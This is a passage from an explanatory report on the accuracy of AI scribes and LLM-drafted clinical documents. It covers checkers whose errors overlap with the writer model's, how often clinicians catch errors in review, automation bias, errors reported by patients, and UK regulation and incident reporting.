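On the scribe notes, both checks caught far more omissions, but about three in four flags were wrong, partly because those notes leave out many facts whose absence a strict reviewer would accept. Some of the false alarms are arguably real omissions, so the last column probably makes the checks look worse than they are. Still, a hospital can't rely on a threshold from a vendor's test set and has to reset it on its own notes.

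Mistakes that the checker shares with the writer are harder to notice because they raise no alarm. In the first version of VeriFact, the same Llama model wrote the summaries, split them into claims and judged those claims. If it misreads an abbreviation when writing, it may misread it the same way when judging. For the final version, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) lists judges from several other model families. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because different models also tend to make the same mistakes.

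Shared mistakes can undermine a statistical guarantee as well. CARE's labelling model and its judge both came from the GPT-5 family. When Bedi and colleagues changed the labels so that they missed the same unsupported statements as the judge, the share of long discharge summaries containing an unflagged unsupported statement rose to 27%, against a target of 15%. The calibration could not reveal the problem because the labels it relied on did not mark those statements as unsupported. Labels from clinicians would remove this particular dependence. A hospital can also test how well the checker catches errors in doses and frequencies by planting some in copies of real notes, such as changing "week" to "day", and counting how many it finds.

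## Review by clinicians and rules for the tools

Most of the automated checks described so far only highlight a suspicious sentence, and a person has to decide whether it is wrong. Most deployments rely mainly on a clinician, who reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

The evidence on how well clinician review works comes from one randomised trial with real patients, several small experiments and surveys, patients' own accounts, and official guidance. All the measurements cover a single review of a single document, so none shows whether an error persists after a second sign-off.

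### What a reviewer needs

To notice that "methotrexate once a day" is wrong, a reviewer needs time and something to compare it with, such as their memory of the visit, the source, or a contradictory detail in the text. A clinician who signs a note minutes after the visit may have all of these, but later reviewers have less and less. The table applies this reasoning to the composite pipeline.

| Document | Likely reviewer | Memory of the conversation | What they can compare it with |
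|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Clinician who saw the patient | Fresh, if they sign soon | Transcript or recording, until the clinic deletes it |
| Record summary | Clinician preparing for the next visit | None, unless they have met the patient | Signed notes |
| Discharge summary | Ward doctor | Usually none | Hospital notes and prescriptions |
| Patient instructions | Ward doctor or nurse | Usually none | Discharge summary |
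| Translation | Translator | None | Instructions in English |

Like the automated checks, later reviewers can confirm that a document matches its input, but they usually can't tell whether the input was right.

Even the first clinician to review a note may be unable to check it against what the patient said. In Rabotin's simulated consultations, interpreters left something out nine times. Six of those omissions carried over into one scribe's notes and seven into the other's. A clinician who speaks no Spanish can't notice that the patient's words are missing, because they never understood them.

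### Errors that doctors missed in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that measured which errors doctors catch in ordinary work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge papers either assembled by staff from standard templates or drafted by an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with model drafts. The researchers planted no errors, so the doctors had to find the model's own mistakes.

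| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected before signing | Share corrected, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition without support in the record | 22 | 18 | 82% (61% to 93%) |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 27% (13% to 48%) |

The intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that each error is independent. They are wide but don't overlap. The doctors corrected 55% of these errors overall, but the rate differed considerably between the two kinds.

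A doctor may notice an unsupported addition because they don't remember anything like it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice, because the doctor expects a term in that place and finds a plausible one, and the draft no longer contains the abbreviation that would reveal the mistake. For example, "MTX" usually means methotrexate, but someone could read it as mitoxantrone, a cancer drug. Yesil gives no separate figures for medicines.

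The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 16 wrong expansions remained. Counting edits would therefore have overstated how thoroughly the doctors reviewed the drafts.

The missed errors caused no obvious harm. Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as serious, and families in both groups understood their instructions equally well. But with only 58 model-drafted records, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as 5%.

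Several signatures on successive documents may look like several checks even when the later reviewers have little chance of catching an error. If four reviewers each had an independent 27% chance of catching a wrong value, 28% of such errors would get past all of them. If the later three saw only text that already contained the wrong value, their chance would be close to zero, and about 73% of the errors would get through.

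### Other detection rates

Reviewing physicians did about as badly in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, catching between a quarter and a third of the planted errors and omissions, according to Fox and colleagues. Clinicians who tested CARE, the highlighting software described earlier, found 50.4% of omissions when working without it. They probably did better than the physicians in Biro's study partly because they had the source text beside the summary. None of these figures covers doses separately.

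Biro and colleagues' physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, although researchers often assume that people find omissions harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, gives the usual reason for this assumption, that a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Given the physicians' results, Fox and colleagues suspect that the large gap they measured between the two is specific to LLM judges.

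Many tools let the reader click on a statement to open the note it came from, but *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that no equivalent exists for missing facts. A doctor can click on "amlodipine stopped" to check it, but has no link to follow if the summary leaves out a patient's penicillin rash.

A clinician who can see the source may still check the output poorly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

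In a study using X-rays and a simulated product, wrong suggestions from the software reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though the readers could see the whole image. These percentages don't carry over to notes, but the study clearly showed automation bias, the tendency to accept what software suggests despite evidence against it.

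### Trust and time

Clinicians also don't read everything they sign. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation reported verifying 70% of the drafted content on average, although most had seen these tools make clinically relevant errors. They may have sensibly concentrated on the riskiest passages, or they may have become complacent, but the survey can't show which.

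Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked their output less completely, and those who had encountered errors before checked more. If that pattern is causal, better models could weaken review, because a doctor who has seen a hundred correct drafts would be less likely to check the methotrexate line in the next one.

Thorough checking also uses up the time that the tools are supposed to save. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, editing the notes from 20 visits would take an hour and a half.

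In a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital, editing model drafts did not clearly save time on discharge summaries. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, 17 eye doctors wrote documents for six simulated patients, either from scratch or by editing model drafts. Editing was about a minute faster per summary, but the confidence interval ran from two and a half minutes faster to half a minute slower. Referrals took longer to write with a draft than from scratch.

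A signature doesn't record how carefully the signer read the text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the study mentioned earlier, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months and formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7%). The signatures don't show whether they read the rest as closely.

### Where review works

Review can remove most serious errors under good conditions. *For the record* cites a study of notes made with speech recognition in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because a misheard word often produces an odd sentence, which reviewers can notice. A language model that rewrites the text can remove that clue.

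Clinicians correct doses in practice. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* lists medication dosages among the details they frequently revise. Some of these edits may add information rather than fix a mistake, and the edits can't show how many wrong doses clinicians overlooked.

Model drafts that doctors edit can also be better than notes that doctors write alone. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, then edited model drafts for the same cases. Independent physicians rated the edited drafts higher for correctness (4.38 out of 5, compared with 4.20) and completeness (4.23, compared with 4.03). Because the six physicians had already written their own notes, they knew each case unusually well when they edited the drafts.

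The unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness, higher than the edited versions, apparently because the doctors had removed details that the raters valued. In terms of the repair formula, a reviewer has an error rate as well as a repair rate.

### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes notice errors that the clinician who signed the note missed. Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, investigated AI scribes after people reported that the tools were putting errors in their records. It published its findings in July 2026, and newspapers reported further details at the end of August.

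Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a representative poll of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people volunteered. Several of these people had noticed errors that a professional had missed. One, a healthcare worker, found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. But another patient wrote that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones.

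The examples about medicines come from the August coverage. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, lists four cases:

- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name, which is a plausible substitution.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant that this doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.
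- A scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have nerve damage.

These cases confirm that such errors reach patients in England, but 44 self-selected stories can't show how often. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

Stanciuc argues that relying on patients leaves the last check to the person least equipped to know what the note should contain, but patients are the best equipped to check some medication facts. A patient who was at the visit knows whether anyone mentioned Prozac, and usually knows which tablets they take. They may also be the only person present at every step of the pipeline. But they can't judge the dose of an unfamiliar drug, and they may not know they need to check. Nearly 90% of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had a recent appointment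 weren't aware of any scribe being used, either because there was none or because nobody told them.

### Which scribes are medical devices in Great Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. On 29 July 2026 it published *Guidance on Ambient Voice Technology-Enabled Products*, which explains when a scribe counts as a medical device. This depends on the product's intended purpose, as shown by its instructions, labelling and advertising. The table summarises some of the guidance's examples.

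| What the product does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a transcript or summary of the visit for a clinician to review | No |
| Turns the conversation into entries for the medication list, for a clinician to confirm | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the record and transcripts, for a clinician to edit | No |
| Only summarises the visit, but the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis and treatment | Yes |
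| Adds suggested diagnoses or treatment options to the summary | Yes |
| Saves transcripts without review and orders follow-up tests by itself | Yes |

Stanciuc states that none of the 27 scribes in use in England is regulated as a medical device. The guidance doesn't confirm this, because it sets criteria without ruling on individual products. A scribe that suggests treatments is a medical device even if its maker adds a disclaimer.

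The distinction between devices and other products doesn't match the risk of a wrong dose. The first three products in the table could together carry a misheard "once a day" from a conversation into the medication list and then into a discharge summary, and none of them would be a device. The fourth is a device, though its summaries may be no more or less accurate than those of the first. The first three examples also assume that a clinician reviews the output, so the limits of that review matter for regulation too.

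Classifying a tool as a medical device would not necessarily lead to independent testing. Only devices in class IIa and above need certification by an approved body, and software of this kind is class I by default, though a product that suggests a diagnosis can move up to class IIa.

Scribes that aren't medical devices must still meet other rules. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* applies clinical safety standards to all digital products in the NHS. Suppliers must document the safety of their product, and the organisation that deploys it must keep a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring plan. A hospital could use that safety case to examine its whole pipeline, including what happens when one product reads another's output. NHS England also runs a registry of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England only checks that their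 submissions are complete.

Ars Technica (2026), in *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up*, reports that Ontario's auditor general found incorrect, incomplete and invented information in the output of AI scribes that the provincial government had recommended. The auditor reviewed tests that used two simulated conversations, which is enough to question how the government chose the products but too few to estimate an error rate.

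### Who answers for the signed text

In England, anyone who uses a scribe must review, validate and approve its output before it is relied on for patient care, according to *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA to hospital boards. The boards should train staff, consider automation bias, make incident reporting clear, and secure contracts that let them respond when a supplier updates its model.

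NHS England's guidance on AI scribes calls liability for harm to patients "complex and largely uncharted". If no other party can be held liable, a patient's claim may fall on the hospital trust or general practice, which can still pursue the supplier.

According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, doctors and patient advocates have criticised this arrangement because it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess. The objection is stronger for later steps. A doctor can reasonably answer for a note about their own consultation, but a ward doctor who signs a discharge summary also takes responsibility for doses from notes they didn't write. The ward doctor has reason to check those doses but may not have the source to check them against.

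Healthwatch England recommends that regulators spell out staff's duty to check summaries and how they should do it. For medicines, a useful rule would be to compare each dose, frequency and status with the prescription, since telling a doctor to "review the note" doesn't specify what to compare it with.

### Less paperwork and little safety data

Supporters of AI scribes have reasonable evidence that the tools help clinicians. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) cites a study of 263 health professionals at six US health systems, where reported burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. That study had no control group. A stronger study, by Lukac and colleagues, compared two scribes with usual documentation. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) reports improvements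 in some burnout measures, but also continuing clinically significant inaccuracies.

Supporters can also point out that human notes contain errors. In a separate Healthwatch England poll, reported by Pharmacy.biz, 23% of adults had noticed mistakes or gaps in their medical records. Of these, 16%, or about 4% of all adults, had found wrong information about their medicines.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* offers a more direct comparison, using simulated primary-care records. Clinicians who rated the summaries found 11 inaccuracies in those written by AI and 12 in those written by clinicians. According to one AI summary, a doctor had increased a patient's metformin, a diabetes drug, because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor did so because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done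 yet. Only the reason was wrong, but the next doctor might conclude from it that metformin was failing and add a second drug.

Critics respond that hardly anyone has measured safety in routine use. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies of scribes. Only four were randomised trials, few formally checked accuracy, and almost none monitored for harm.

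The two sides mostly discuss different outcomes. The benefit to clinicians is better documented than any effect on accuracy, whether good or bad. To settle the question of accuracy, a hospital would have to compare signed notes made with and without a scribe against recordings of the same visits, since drafts don't show the effect of the clinician's review. A study of a pipeline would also have to compare the documents that other models later write from those notes.

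### What incident reports can and cannot show

Incident reports can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to test for, and show how it affected a patient. Several similar reports soon after a software update can also point to a fault. But like the doctors' comments on scribes described earlier, incident reports are likely to miss errors that look plausible.

Clinicians' reports can't provide an error rate. Suppose one in 1,000 notes written by an AI scribe contains a wrong dose, clinicians notice a quarter of these errors, and they report a tenth of those they notice. A million notes would then contain 1,000 wrong doses and produce 25 reports. If the number of reports fell to 12, the scribe might have improved, or clinicians might have started checking less.

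Errors that cross several steps are even harder to trace. If a scribe changes methotrexate from weekly to daily and a discharge summary repeats the error, the person who finds it may report a discharge or prescribing mistake without mentioning the scribe. If four documents contain the same error, staff may report it once, or several times as if the errors were unrelated.

Gefen describes how hard it can be to trace an error even in a short chain. A urologist's letter falsely stated that an Australian patient took small doses of psychedelic mushrooms, and offered this as a possible explanation for earlier bleeding around her kidney. After the patient found the error, the urologist corrected the letter but could only suspect that the dictation or transcription had introduced it.

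The duty to report serious incidents also depends on whether the product is a medical device, according to NHS England's guidance. Makers of medical devices must by law report these incidents to the MHRA. For scribes in general, the guidance advises organisations to clarify the process for detecting, reporting and managing serious incidents.

Reports would be more useful if hospitals kept each unedited draft, the documents the model had read, and a record of the software version. Investigators could then find the first document with the wrong dose and see whether a reviewer had changed that line. Yesil's article on the emergency department trial recommends routinely comparing unedited drafts with final records, which would also find errors that nobody reported. Keeping recordings and transcripts for longer would let investigators trace errors back to the conversation, but would somewhat reduce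 patients' privacy.
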